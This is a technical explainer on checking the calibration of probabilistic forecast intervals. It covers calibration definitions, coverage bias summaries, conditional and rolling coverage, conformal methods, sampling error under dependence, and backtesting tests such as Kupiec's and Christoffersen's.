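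Auto-calibration is hard to check because a forecaster may never issue exactly the same interval twice. Allen and colleagues therefore propose isotonic calibration, which lies between the other two. It uses an ordering in which one interval is higher than another if neither of its bounds is lower and at least one is higher. For example, 5 to 12 MW is higher than 4 to 11 MW, but neither 4 to 11 MW nor 3 to 12 MW is higher than the other.

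The easiest way to compare the three definitions is to ask whether someone could improve the bounds by following a fixed rule. The quantile score measures improvement. It is a penalty that is lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true quantile.

- If the intervals are unconditionally calibrated, nobody can reduce the average penalty by moving all the lower bounds, or all the upper bounds, by the same amount.
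- If they are isotonically calibrated, nobody can reduce it with a rule that preserves the order, meaning that neither new bound of a higher interval is ever below the corresponding new bound of an interval beneath it in the order.
- If they are auto-calibrated, nobody can reduce it with any rule that uses only the interval itself.

Moving all the bounds by the same amount preserves their order, and order-preserving rules are only some of the possible rules. Auto-calibration therefore implies isotonic calibration, which in turn implies unconditional calibration. The reverse implications do not hold in general.

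A forecaster can be isotonically calibrated without being auto-calibrated if she gets the order of her bounds wrong. Suppose she issues intervals of 4 to 11 MW and 4 to 14 MW equally often. With each interval, output exceeds the upper bound 10% of the time, but it falls below 4 MW in 5% of cases with the narrower interval and 15% with the wider one. Correcting each interval separately would mean raising the lower bound of the narrower one and reducing that of the wider one. This would reverse the order, because 4 to 14 MW is the higher interval. The best rule that preserves the order leaves both lower bounds at 4 MW, and output falls below them 10% of the time on average.

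Allen and colleagues prove that isotonic calibration implies auto-calibration if the best correction preserves the order of the intervals. They consider this a natural requirement for informative forecasts, since a higher interval should usually mean a higher outcome. They estimate how far intervals are from isotonic calibration by splitting the interval score, which combines the width of an interval with a penalty for misses. This typically takes at least 500 forecasts.

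Gneiting and Resin explain that a full predictive distribution is auto-calibrated if it is ideal, in the stronger sense, relative to some set of information, and that an auto-calibrated distribution is always ideal relative to the information in the forecast itself. An auto-calibrated forecaster may therefore know very little. If a forecaster gives the same interval every time and the outcome is continuous, the three kinds of interval calibration are equivalent, so the climatological interval satisfies all of them.

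### Six simulated forecasters

To illustrate these definitions, Allen and colleagues simulated 1,000 outcomes using Gneiting and colleagues' method and compared the 90% intervals of six forecasters. In the table, N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and the sign of ±1 is random each time.

| Forecaster | Predictive distribution | Empirical coverage | Average width | Calibration |
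| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | 88% | 3.29 | All three kinds |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | 91% | 4.65 | All three kinds |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ ± 1, 1) | 89% | 3.68 | Unconditional only |
| Mean-biased | N(μ ± 1, 1) | 73% | 3.29 | None |
| Sign-biased | N(−μ, 1) | 56% | 3.29 | None |
| Mixed | N(0, 2) or N(−μ, 1), at random | 73% | 3.95 | None |

The last three forecasters are clearly unreliable, with coverage biases of −17, −34 and −17 points. The first three are hard to tell apart by coverage. The ideal forecaster (−2 points) would rank third by size of bias, behind the unfocused (−1) and climatological (+1) forecasters, but all three have an expected bias of zero, and a deviation of about one point is typical with 1,000 independent outcomes.

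A longer test period would not solve this. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, and the 90% intervals of the ideal, climatological and unfocused forecasters contained 90.0%, 90.7% and 90.1% of them. The 50% intervals contained 51.2%, 51.3% and 50.1%, so the unfocused forecaster came closest to the nominal level. But the climatological forecaster's 90% intervals were 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's, and the unfocused forecaster's were 12% wider.

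The unfocused forecaster's mistake is particularly hard to find. She knows μ, but she gives half of the probability to a distribution whose mean is 1 too high or 1 too low. When it is too high, 9.0% of outcomes fall below her 90% interval and 1.0% above it. When it is too low, these figures swap. Either way, the interval has exactly a 90% chance of containing the outcome, so even an evaluator who could calculate the coverage of each interval separately would find no error.

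The error shows up in the tails when the evaluator also considers where the interval lies. If her interval is centred on 2, the added distribution was probably too high, because values of μ near 1.5 are more common than values near 2.5. About 8% of outcomes then fall below the interval and 2% above. For intervals centred on −2, the reverse is true. Her forecasts are not isotonically calibrated, because moving high intervals down a little and low intervals up a little would improve them while preserving their order.

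Equal coverage biases can also hide large differences between unreliable forecasters. The mean-biased and mixed forecasters both have 73% coverage, but the mean-biased forecaster is never more than 1 away from the true mean, while the mixed forecaster reverses the true mean's sign half of the time. The mixed forecaster's average interval score is 10.46, against 6.55 for the mean-biased forecaster (lower is better).

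The same problem arises with real data. Allen and colleagues evaluated eight machine-learning methods that forecast how many comments a Facebook post would receive. On 8,190 test posts, the 90% intervals of all eight contained between 89% and 91% of outcomes. One method, based on random forests, had 90% coverage and an average width of 1.62, while a neural network that predicted the quantiles directly had 89% coverage and an average width of 1.57. Their interval scores differed much more, at 7.56 and 4.34, which implies that when the random forests missed, the outcome was on average more than twice as far from the interval as when the neural network missed.

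## Coverage across nominal levels, lead times and conditions

A predictive distribution gives a central interval at every nominal level, so an evaluator can calculate a coverage bias at each level. Evaluators usually view these together by plotting empirical coverage on the vertical axis against nominal coverage on the horizontal axis. If the forecasts are reliable, the curve lies close to the diagonal. A curve above the diagonal means the intervals contained too many outcomes, and a curve below it means they contained too few.

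Forecasters call this plot a reliability diagram, but they also use that name for a plot of quantile forecasts, with τ on the horizontal axis and the share of outcomes below the quantile forecast on the vertical axis. Bosse and colleagues explain that, in the quantile version, the meaning of each side of the diagonal changes at the median. When intervals are too wide, the low quantile forecasts are too low and the high ones are too high, so the curve lies below the diagonal on the left half of the plot and above it on the right half. When intervals are too narrow, the pattern is reversed. When the whole forecast is too high or too low, the curve stays on one side of the diagonal.

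A deviation of 2 percentage points is hard to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%. Pinson and colleagues therefore plot only the deviation, so the diagonal becomes a horizontal line at zero and the vertical axis needs to cover only a few points. Their deviation has the opposite sign to d(τ), so their curves are flipped vertically. In one of their examples, every deviation is smaller than 2 points, but the quantile forecasts below the median are slightly too high and those above it are slightly too low. They conclude that the predictive distributions are slightly too narrow.

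The table gives the deviations, in percentage points, for three wrong forecasts of outcomes that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Error in the forecast | d(0.1) | d(0.25) | d(0.5) | d(0.75) | d(0.9) | B(50%) | B(80%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread 20% too small | +5.3 | +4.5 | 0 | −4.5 | −5.3 | −8.9 | −10.5 |
| Spread 25% too large | −4.5 | −5.0 | 0 | +5.0 | +4.5 | +10.1 | +9.1 |
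| Mean too high by 0.5 | +11.7 | +18.1 | +19.1 | +13.0 | +6.3 | −5.1 | −5.5 |

An interval plot would show the last two columns, where the forecast with the wrong mean looks like one whose intervals are slightly too narrow. Widening the intervals would correct the coverage but leave the mean wrong. The quantile columns make the mistake obvious, because all five deviations are positive and the largest is at the median.

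Another common plot uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which replaces each outcome with the forecast probability of that value or a lower one. An outcome equal to the 0.3 quantile forecast gets a PIT value of 0.3. If the forecasts are reliable and the outcome is continuous, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each bar of a ten-bar histogram contains about 10% of them.

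The histogram and the quantile plot contain the same information. The first bar is the share of outcomes below the 0.1 quantile forecast, the first two bars together are the share below the 0.2 quantile forecast, and so on. The eight middle bars add up to the coverage of the 80% interval. When the spread is 20% too small, the histogram is U-shaped, with 15.3% of outcomes in each outer bar and about 8% in each of the two central bars. When the spread is 25% too large, it has a hump, with 5.5% in each outer bar and about 12% in each of the two central bars. When the mean is too high by 0.5, it slopes down to the right, with 21.7% in the first bar and 3.7% in the last.

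Pinson and colleagues prefer the deviation plot because it shows the bias of each quantile forecast directly, whereas readers of a histogram have to add up bars. A flat histogram is also no stronger evidence of calibration than a curve on the diagonal, since errors in different forecasts can cancel in both.

### Signed and absolute averages

Ranking twenty models from twenty plots is hard, so evaluators often summarise each model's deviations in one number. That number depends on whether they keep the deviations' signs.

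Suppose a model issues equally many 80% intervals for two lead times, and they contain 88% of outcomes at the first lead time and 72% at the second. Pooled coverage is 80%, so the pooled bias is zero, but the mean absolute bias across the two lead times is 8 percentage points. Someone who uses only the forecasts for the second lead time will see 28% of outcomes fall outside the intervals instead of 20%.

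Errors at different nominal levels can cancel in the same way. If a model's 20% intervals contain 28% of outcomes and its 80% intervals contain 72%, the mean bias is again zero and the mean absolute bias 8 points. This happens when the outcomes have a sharper peak and longer tails than the forecasts. For example, suppose outcomes follow a Laplace distribution, which has this shape, and a forecaster issues normal distributions with the right mean but only 75% of the true standard deviation. Her intervals then have these biases:

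| Nominal coverage | Empirical coverage | Coverage bias (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 23.6% | +3.6 |
| 40% | 42.7% | +2.7 |
| 60% | 59.0% | −1.0 |
| 80% | 74.3% | −5.7 |

There are several ways to summarise this column:

- The mean signed bias is −0.1 points. With the sign reversed, this is the centered calibration error of Adler and colleagues.
- The mean absolute bias is 3.2 points.
- The root mean square bias is 3.6 points. To calculate it, the evaluator squares the four biases, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large errors more weight.
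- The maximum absolute bias is 5.7 points.

The four numbers are always in this order of size, ignoring the sign of the mean. Only the signed mean shows the direction of the bias, and it is also the only one that can be zero when individual biases are not.

Evaluators also average over quantile forecasts. The probability calibration measure that Adler and colleagues rely on most, the probabilistic calibration error, is the mean absolute quantile bias over nine levels:

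PCE = [|d(0.1)| + |d(0.2)| + … + |d(0.9)|] / 9

It is zero if every quantile forecast has the right share of outcomes below it. It reaches its maximum, 0.5, when every outcome falls below all nine quantile forecasts or when every outcome falls above all nine. The table compares it with the two signed averages, using the same nine quantile levels and the four interval levels above.

| Error in the forecast | Mean coverage bias (points) | Mean quantile bias (points) | Mean absolute quantile bias (points) |
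| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread 20% too small | −8.0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Spread 25% too large | +8.4 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Mean too high by 0.5 | −4.4 | +15.1 | 15.1 |
| Normal forecasts of Laplace outcomes | −0.1 | 0 | 1.4 |

The mean quantile bias is no use for detecting a wrong spread. If intervals are too narrow by the same amount on both sides, the biases at 0.1 and 0.9 cancel, as do those at 0.2 and 0.8. In Pinson and colleagues' example, the overall bias would be close to zero although the distributions are too narrow. They warn that averaging "would dilute the information" about each quantile.

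The probabilistic calibration error detects both kinds of mistake, but its values look small next to a coverage bias. In the first row, intervals that are 8 points short on average have an error of 3.6 points, because an interval's bias combines the biases at its two bounds. When the errors are symmetric, the mean absolute coverage bias over these four levels is 2.25 times the probabilistic calibration error. Adler and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that values below 0.05 are much better than values above 0.15. With symmetric errors, a value of 0.05 still corresponds to a mean absolute coverage bias of about 11 points.

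### The order of pooled and conditional errors

An evaluator who takes absolute values must also decide when to take them. Adler and colleagues pool all lead times first, so errors at different lead times can cancel before the absolute value is calculated. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* compares this with three stricter measures, all of which average over the same quantile levels:

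- The pooled error combines all lead times and then takes the absolute quantile bias.
- The average over lead times takes the absolute bias at each lead time separately and then averages.
- The quantile-conditioned average also separates forecasts by the value of the quantile forecast. Among all cases where the 0.1 quantile forecast is about 4 MW, for instance, 10% of outcomes should fall below it.
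- The quantile-conditioned maximum is the same error at the worst lead time.

Each measure is at least as large as the one before it. An example with a single quantile level, τ = 0.1, shows why. Suppose a model makes equally many forecasts one and two days ahead, and at each lead time half of its quantile forecasts are low and half are high. The table gives the share of outcomes below the quantile forecast, which should be 10% in every cell.

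| Lead time | Low quantile forecast | High quantile forecast | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| Two days | 4% | 20% | 12% |

Over all forecasts, 10% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile forecast, so the pooled error is zero. The biases at the two lead times are −2 and +2 points, so the average absolute bias over lead times is 2 points. The four cells are off by 8, 4, 6 and 10 points, so the quantile-conditioned average is 7 points. Averaging the cell errors within each lead time gives 6 points one day ahead and 8 points two days ahead, so the maximum over lead times is 8 points.

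The proof for the general case uses the fact that the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. The pooled bias at each quantile level is the average of the biases at the different lead times, so its absolute value cannot exceed their average absolute value. Similarly, the bias at one lead time is the average of the biases for its different predicted values, so separating those values cannot reduce the error. Finally, no average can be larger than its largest member. The measures are equal when no biases cancel and no lead time is worse than the others. Biases do not cancel if, for example, they have the same sign at each level across all lead times and predicted values.

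The largest unconditional error at any lead time is at least as large as the average over lead times, but it can be larger or smaller than the quantile-conditioned average. It also tends to grow with the number of lead times, so a 48-hour forecast will usually score worse on it than a 12-hour forecast.

The pooled error can be a poor guide to coverage at a particular lead time. In one of the paper's examples, Moirai-Small, a pretrained time-series model, forecasts hourly traffic speeds in Seattle. The pooled error is only 0.8 points, but the average error over the 48 lead times is 9.8 points. Coverage rises and falls with the time of day, and the errors at individual lead times reach 38 points.

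For hourly air pollution, the same model's calibration error depends on the value it predicts. Only 2% of outcomes fall below its 0.1 quantile forecast when that forecast is among the lowest fifth at its lead time, but 26% do when it is among the highest fifth. The average error is 3.2 points over lead times and 7.1 points when conditioned on the predicted quantile. The paper finds this pattern in several other models and datasets, and describes the forecasts as too extreme, with high forecasts too high and low ones too low.

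Estimating the quantile-conditioned error requires deciding which predicted values to group together. The paper uses isotonic regression, which chooses the groups automatically and requires that the share of outcomes below the quantile forecast never decreases as the forecast rises. This suits forecasts that are too extreme, but it can completely miss the error in forecasts that are not extreme enough. For example, if all outcomes fall below the median forecast when it is low and none do when it is high, the true error is 50 points, but the regression merges the two groups and estimates an error of zero.

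Errors that cancel are also harder to correct. Suppose the forecaster with 88% coverage at one lead time and 72% at the other applies the same correction to both. Widening her intervals leaves the first at least 8 points too high, and narrowing them leaves the second at least 8 points too low, so the mean absolute bias is at least 4 points either way. This is half the difference between the original mean absolute bias and the original pooled bias. The paper proves the same limit for any correction that changes the probability levels of the quantile forecasts in the same way at all lead times. For the Seattle traffic speeds, a correction of this kind, fitted on earlier forecasts, raised the average error on later ones from 10.5 to 11.7 points. The forecaster needs a separate correction for each lead time or, for the Seattle data, each hour of the day.

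### Seasons and other conditions

Lead time is only one way to group forecasts. Pinson and colleagues define correct conditional coverage as reliability under any grouping of the pairs of forecasts and outcomes. They apply this at Klim by grouping forecasts by predicted power.

The groups in this definition should depend only on information available when the forecaster issued the forecast, such as the season, the lead time or the predicted wind speed. Taken literally, the definition also allows groups chosen by outcome, and no forecast could be reliable in those. If an evaluator picks out the hours in which a wind farm produced far more than usual, many outcomes will lie above their intervals even if every forecast was ideal.

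Poor coverage in a group may mean that the forecaster lacked the information that defines the group, not that she misused the information she had. A forecaster who ignores wind direction can be reliable given what she knows and still have 70% coverage in easterly winds and 90% in westerly ones. This difference is still useful because it suggests that she should add wind direction to her model.

Seasons are a natural choice when outcomes are harder to forecast at some times of the year. Duerst and Schöley (2024), in *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, forecast weekly deaths in 23 European countries. They fitted a model to five years of data at a time and forecast the next two years. They then compared two kinds of 95% interval. One came from the model's own negative binomial distribution, a common choice for counts. The other came from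 the errors of earlier forecasts, to which they fitted a skewed distribution whose spread could vary over the year. For test data from 2016 to 2018, coverage was:

| Source of the interval | Whole year | Dec–Feb | Mar–May | Jun–Aug | Sep–Nov |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative binomial model | 93% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| Earlier forecast errors | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

Over the whole year, the negative binomial intervals have the smaller bias, −2 points against −4. But they missed 15% of outcomes in winter, three times the stated rate, and only 1% in autumn. The model allows for more deaths in winter, but it assumes that the forecast error is about the same percentage of expected deaths all year. That percentage is larger in winter, because some flu waves are much worse than others.

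How the two methods compare depends on the summary. Across the four seasons, the mean absolute bias is almost equal, at 4.5 points for the negative binomial intervals and 4.3 for the intervals based on earlier errors. The root mean square bias is 5.7 against 4.7, and the maximum is 10 against 6. The intervals based on earlier errors are a little too narrow in every season, which is easier to fix than being far too narrow in one season and too wide in another. They also have the better interval score over the year.

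The choice matters when researchers use such intervals to decide whether a rise in deaths is unusual. With the negative binomial intervals, deaths in most countries must be 8–12% above the forecast to fall outside the 95% interval, whatever the season. With the other intervals, the threshold varies over the year and can reach 16%, or more in small populations such as Luxembourg's. A winter week with 13% more deaths than expected could therefore count as unusual with the negative binomial intervals but not with the others.

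The number of countries and weeks makes the winter figures look more certain than they are, because the test data include only a few winters and a severe flu season affects many weeks and neighbouring countries at once. The figures also combine all 23 countries, so errors in different countries could still cancel within a season.

### Coverage over time

Seasons are easy to define in advance, but a model can also become unreliable at times that nobody expected. To find such periods, an evaluator can calculate coverage over a window that moves through the test period. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, use windows of 100 consecutive forecasts. Their rolling coverage error is the root mean square difference between the coverage in each window and the nominal coverage c:

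rolling coverage error = √[mean over all windows of (coverage in window − c)²]

For daily bike rentals in the Washington area, three pretrained models had coverage close to the nominal 80% over the whole test period, but coverage fell below 60% in some windows. The models' errors were much larger in summer, when more people rent bikes, and their intervals did not widen enough.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, calculate the absolute difference between observed and nominal miss rates in every window of 100 or 250 forecasts and report the largest, the worst-window error, instead of an average. If a model's 90% intervals miss 10% of outcomes overall but 35% in the 100 forecasts after a sudden change, the worst-window error is at least 25 percentage points. In a long test period, 100 bad forecasts would hardly affect the rolling coverage error,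 let alone the overall bias.

The window length is a compromise between detecting short periods of poor coverage and limiting noise. A window of 100 daily forecasts covers more than three months, so a fortnight of poor coverage can go unnoticed. The fortnight would show up in a window of 14 forecasts, but each outcome would change the measured coverage by about 7 percentage points.

These checks are especially important for methods that guarantee the right coverage on average. Conformal prediction is the best-known example. In its simplest form, a forecaster sorts 99 past errors by absolute size and extends the interval on each side of the point forecast by the 80th smallest. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, the new error has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the outcome if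 the new error is among the 80 smallest, which has a probability of 80%.

This argument works for any forecasting model, however poor, which is why the method is popular. But the 80% is an average over all the cases that might come next. If three quarters of hours are calm and the rest are stormy, coverage could be 90% in the calm hours and 50% in the stormy ones.

Time series also tend to violate the assumption of exchangeability, since a change in the weather or the economy makes recent errors more relevant than old ones. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, does without the assumption. It adjusts the miss rate it aims for after every outcome:

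new rate = old rate + γ × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. For 80% intervals and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the rate by 0.004, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.001, which narrows it.

The long-run guarantee holds because the rate stays within narrow limits. If it drops below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the rate falls again. Over a long period, the rate's increases and decreases must therefore nearly balance. Four hits raise the rate as much as one miss lowers it, so coverage approaches 80%.

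This argument does not require the hits and misses to be spread evenly over time. In principle, the method could behave like the forecaster who reaches 80% coverage by mixing extremely wide intervals with extremely narrow ones. El Halabi and Brandt stress that the guarantee does not apply to coverage at a particular time. It is also weak in short test periods. With a step size of 0.005, a starting rate of 0.2 and forecasts one step ahead, their formula guarantees a coverage bias within 16 points after 1,000 forecasts and within 1.6 points after 10,000. These limits grow in proportion to the lead time, because the method adjusts to each miss later.

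Cho and Matteson's results show how far average and local coverage can differ. The table gives their figures for 80% intervals for Colorado River flow, one to four steps ahead, based on forecasts from the pretrained model Chronos. Quantile tracking is a related method that adjusts the width of the interval directly after each hit or miss.

| Method | Overall coverage | Rolling coverage error (points) |
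| --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos's own intervals | 82.2% | 8.9 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 80.4% | 19.2 |
| Quantile tracking | 80.5% | 17.7 |
| Volatility-corrected intervals | 80.3% | 6.2 |

Both conformal methods brought overall coverage closer to 80% but roughly doubled the rolling coverage error. Someone who checked only the coverage bias would have preferred them to the original intervals. One likely reason for the larger rolling error is that both methods adjust by the same amount after a narrow miss and a huge one, so they are slow to react when errors suddenly grow. Cho and Matteson's method forecasts the size of the next error from the size of recent ones and scales the interval accordingly. It had the smallest rolling error in most of their comparisons, but it doesn't guarantee average coverage and depends on a good model of how error sizes change.

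### False alarms in small and numerous groups

Dividing a test period into groups makes chance deviations larger, because each group contains fewer outcomes. For this reason, Pinson and colleagues accept larger deviations when they divide their data into ten groups. They also give each group the same number of forecasts. With fixed boundaries, such as every 2 MW of predicted power, some groups would contain very few forecasts.

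Small groups especially distort the mean absolute bias. Suppose a perfectly reliable model issues 50 independent 80% intervals for each of 24 lead times. Chance alone will produce a mean absolute bias of about 4.5 points across the lead times, even though the deviations mostly cancel in the pooled bias. An evaluator could easily mistake this for a problem that pooling had hidden. Mean absolute biases are therefore comparable between models only if the groups are the same size.

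The rolling coverage error has a similar floor. Reliable 80% intervals with independent outcomes would have an error of about 4 points in windows of 100 forecasts, so the volatility-corrected intervals, with an error of 6.2 points, are closer to reliable than they appear.

The worst-window error is even more sensitive to chance because it picks the most extreme of many windows. El Halabi and Brandt's simulations typically have 90% intervals and 7,000 time steps, enough for 70 separate windows of 100 forecasts. Even if every interval is perfectly reliable and the outcomes are independent, there is a 57% chance that coverage in at least one of these windows is off by 8 percentage points or more. The chance is higher still when overlapping windows are included. The measure works best for comparing methods on the same series, or for comparing a method's error with the value that a reliable forecaster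 would get.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* estimates such a value by shuffling. To test whether coverage depends on the predicted value, it keeps the quantile forecasts in place and randomly exchanges the records of hits and misses between series of the same length. This removes any real connection between the forecasts and the records but preserves the overall coverage at each lead time. Repeating the shuffle 999 times shows how large the difference between the quantile-conditioned and unconditional errors tends to be by chance.

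For datasets with fewer than 50 forecast windows, that difference averaged 6.3 points, of which 4.3 were noise. With at least 1,000 windows, it averaged 3.5 points, of which 1.1 were noise. Most of the apparent dependence on the predicted value in small datasets was therefore noise. The test often fails to detect real dependence when there are few windows, so a result that is not significant does not prove that coverage is the same for all predicted values.

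Outcomes equal to a quantile forecast can also make a calibrated forecast look biased, however much data there is. At night, solar power output is zero, and so are all quantiles of a perfect forecast. Counting these outcomes as below the 0.1 quantile gives a bias of +90 points. Daytime forecasts dilute this error in the overall average, but grouping by predicted value isolates it.

The number of groups matters as well as their size. If an evaluator tests 20 independent groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing forecasts by season and hour of the day gives 96 groups, of which about five would look unreliable by chance. An evaluator who searches many groups should therefore treat the worst result as tentative and check it on new data. A few groups chosen in advance for a good reason, like winter in the mortality study, provide much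 stronger evidence.

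## Sampling error and dependence between forecasts

To interpret a coverage bias, an evaluator needs to know how large a deviation chance alone can produce when the model is perfectly reliable.

Suppose every 80% interval has an 80% chance of containing its outcome. An interval scores 1 if it contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, so the scores average 0.8 in the long run. A score of 1 is 0.2 above this average and a score of 0 is 0.8 below it, so the variance of a score, which is its mean squared distance from the average, is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. For any nominal coverage c, the same calculation gives c(1 − c).

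If hits and misses are independent, their variances add up, so the total number of hits has a variance of N × c(1 − c). Empirical coverage is this total divided by N, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N². This leaves c(1 − c)/N, and the square root is the standard error:

SE = √[c(1 − c) / N]

For 80% intervals and 720 hourly forecasts, the equivalent of the one-month test period of Lin and colleagues, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. Because a normally distributed quantity lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time, a perfectly reliable model will have a bias between about −2.9 and +2.9 points in 95% of such test periods. The earlier example of 590 hits in 720 hours, with a bias of +1.9 points, is within this range.

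The table gives the 95% margin, in percentage points, for other test periods. A bias outside the margin is significant at the 5% level.

| Number of forecasts | 50% intervals | 80% intervals | 95% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | ±13.9 | ±11.1 | ±6.0 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±7.8 | ±4.3 |
| 250 | ±6.2 | ±5.0 | ±2.7 |
| 720 | ±3.7 | ±2.9 | ±1.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.5 | ±1.4 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±1.1 | ±0.6 |
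| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.8 | ±0.4 |

If a model's true bias equals the margin, its measured bias will be significant only about half of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true bias must be about 1.4 times the margin, or 4.2 percentage points for 80% intervals and 720 forecasts. Detecting a bias half as large takes four times as many forecasts.

The normal approximation behind the table is poor when the expected number of misses is small. For example, the bias of 95% intervals cannot exceed +5 points, so with 50 forecasts it cannot reach the upper margin of 6.0 points. The binomial distribution gives exact results. It takes 72 forecasts without a miss to show, at the 5% level, that 95% intervals are too wide.

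### Why misses cluster

Hits and misses are often not independent. If a weather front arrives three hours late, a wind farm's output may fall outside its intervals for several hours in a row. Pinson and colleagues explain that weather forecast errors tend to persist, and that a power model adds to the correlation if it uses recent output as an input.

How much an ideal forecaster's misses cluster depends on the lead time. If she forecasts one hour ahead, she already knows whether the last output fell inside its interval. If a miss makes another miss more likely, she can widen the next interval, so her misses will not cluster. If she forecasts 24 hours ahead, she issues each forecast before seeing the outcomes of the previous 23, so her misses can cluster within a day even if every forecast is ideal. Correlation between misses 24 or more hours apart would still show that she had ignored useful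 information.

Clustering makes empirical coverage more variable, because one stormy day can add many misses at once. If ρ₁ is the correlation between hits one hour apart, ρ₂ the correlation two hours apart, and so on, then in a long test period the number of independent forecasts that would give the same standard error is approximately

effective sample size = N / [1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)].

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 to the power of the lag, so 0.6 after one hour, 0.36 after two and 0.22 after three. These correlations add up to 1.5, and the divisor is 4. The 720 forecasts then carry as much information about coverage as 180 independent ones, and the margin doubles from 2.9 to 5.8 points. The result is sensitive to the correlation:

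| Correlation between neighbouring hits | Effective sample size | 95% margin for 80% intervals (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 720 | ±2.9 |
| 0.2 | 480 | ±3.6 |
| 0.4 | 309 | ±4.5 |
| 0.6 | 180 | ±5.8 |
| 0.8 | 80 | ±8.8 |
| 0.9 | 38 | ±12.7 |

Forecasts with long lead times can easily be this dependent. Suppose the error 24 hours ahead is the sum of 24 independent, normally distributed shocks of equal size, one for each hour. Errors in neighbouring hours then share 23 of their 24 shocks. Even with ideal intervals, a month of hourly forecasts (720) measures coverage only about as precisely as 60 independent forecasts would. The margin of error for 80% intervals is then about 10 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 80% coverage from 72%.

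Misses also cluster across places, because the same weather front passes over many wind farms. If hits at any two of m farms have correlation r in the same hour, the m farms provide as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent farms. For 20 farms and a correlation of 0.3, this equals only 3.0 independent farms. The number can never exceed 1/r, or 3.3 here, so lengthening the test period helps much more than adding farms.

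Authors disagree about how much dependence matters in practice. Valentin (2026) writes in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* that dependence over time is typically weak enough for standard calibration tests to remain valid. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* that dependence often violates the assumptions of conformal methods for time series. Valentin's view is reasonable for good one-step-ahead forecasts, but not for hourly forecasts made a day ahead.

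### Tests of coverage and independence

The best-known tests of coverage come from finance. Banks forecast their value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, typically 1% or 5%. Value at risk is a quantile, but the tests work equally well for intervals. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test of whether the miss rate is correct. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most evaluations checked only average coverage, and added tests for clustering of misses. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, gives the formulas for both kinds of test.

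For example, suppose that 173 of 720 outcomes fall outside their 80% intervals. The miss rate is 24.0% and the coverage bias is −4.0 points. Kupiec's test has three steps:

1. Calculate the probability of this record of hits and misses if the true miss rate is the nominal 20%. With independent outcomes, it is 0.2¹⁷³ × 0.8⁵⁴⁷.
2. Calculate the same probability using the observed miss rate, which gives 0.240¹⁷³ × 0.760⁵⁴⁷. No other constant miss rate makes the record more probable.
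3. Divide the first probability by the second, take the natural logarithm and multiply by −2.

The result is 7.0. If the intervals are reliable and the test period is long, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that the miss rate is 20%, with a p-value of about 0.8%.

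Wallis (2001) recasts these likelihood ratio tests as Pearson chi-squared tests, which compare observed and expected counts. For coverage, the Pearson statistic is the squared ratio of the bias to its standard error, here (4.03 / 1.49)² = 7.3. Kupiec's test therefore adds little to the standard error when the test period is long.

Christoffersen's independence test also uses the order of the misses. The evaluator counts how often a hit or a miss follows each kind of outcome. Suppose the record, including one earlier outcome to start the first pair, gives these counts:

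| Previous hour | Hit | Miss | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit | 494 | 53 | 9.7% |
| Miss | 53 | 120 | 69.4% |

If the misses were independent, both miss rates would be close to 24%. The evaluator calculates the probability of the record using one miss rate for all hours, divides it by the probability using the two rates in the table, and again multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by −2. The result is 233, far above the threshold of 3.84.

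The conditional coverage test combines both requirements. It compares a constant miss rate of 20% with the two observed rates, and its statistic is the sum of the other two tests' statistics, 7 + 233 = 240. The threshold is 5.99 because the test has two degrees of freedom. Pajhede recommends using this decomposition after a rejection to see whether the cause is the miss rate, the clustering or both. Here the clustering contributes far more. A model with exactly 144 misses would have no coverage bias, but it would still fail the combined test if its misses were this clustered.

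These tests have limited power. Christoffersen's independence test uses only pairs of consecutive forecasts, and Pajhede reports that it often failed to detect clustered misses in simulations built to resemble financial returns. He therefore compares the miss rate after at least one miss in the last k forecasts with the miss rate after none, and suggests setting k to 5, 10 or 20.

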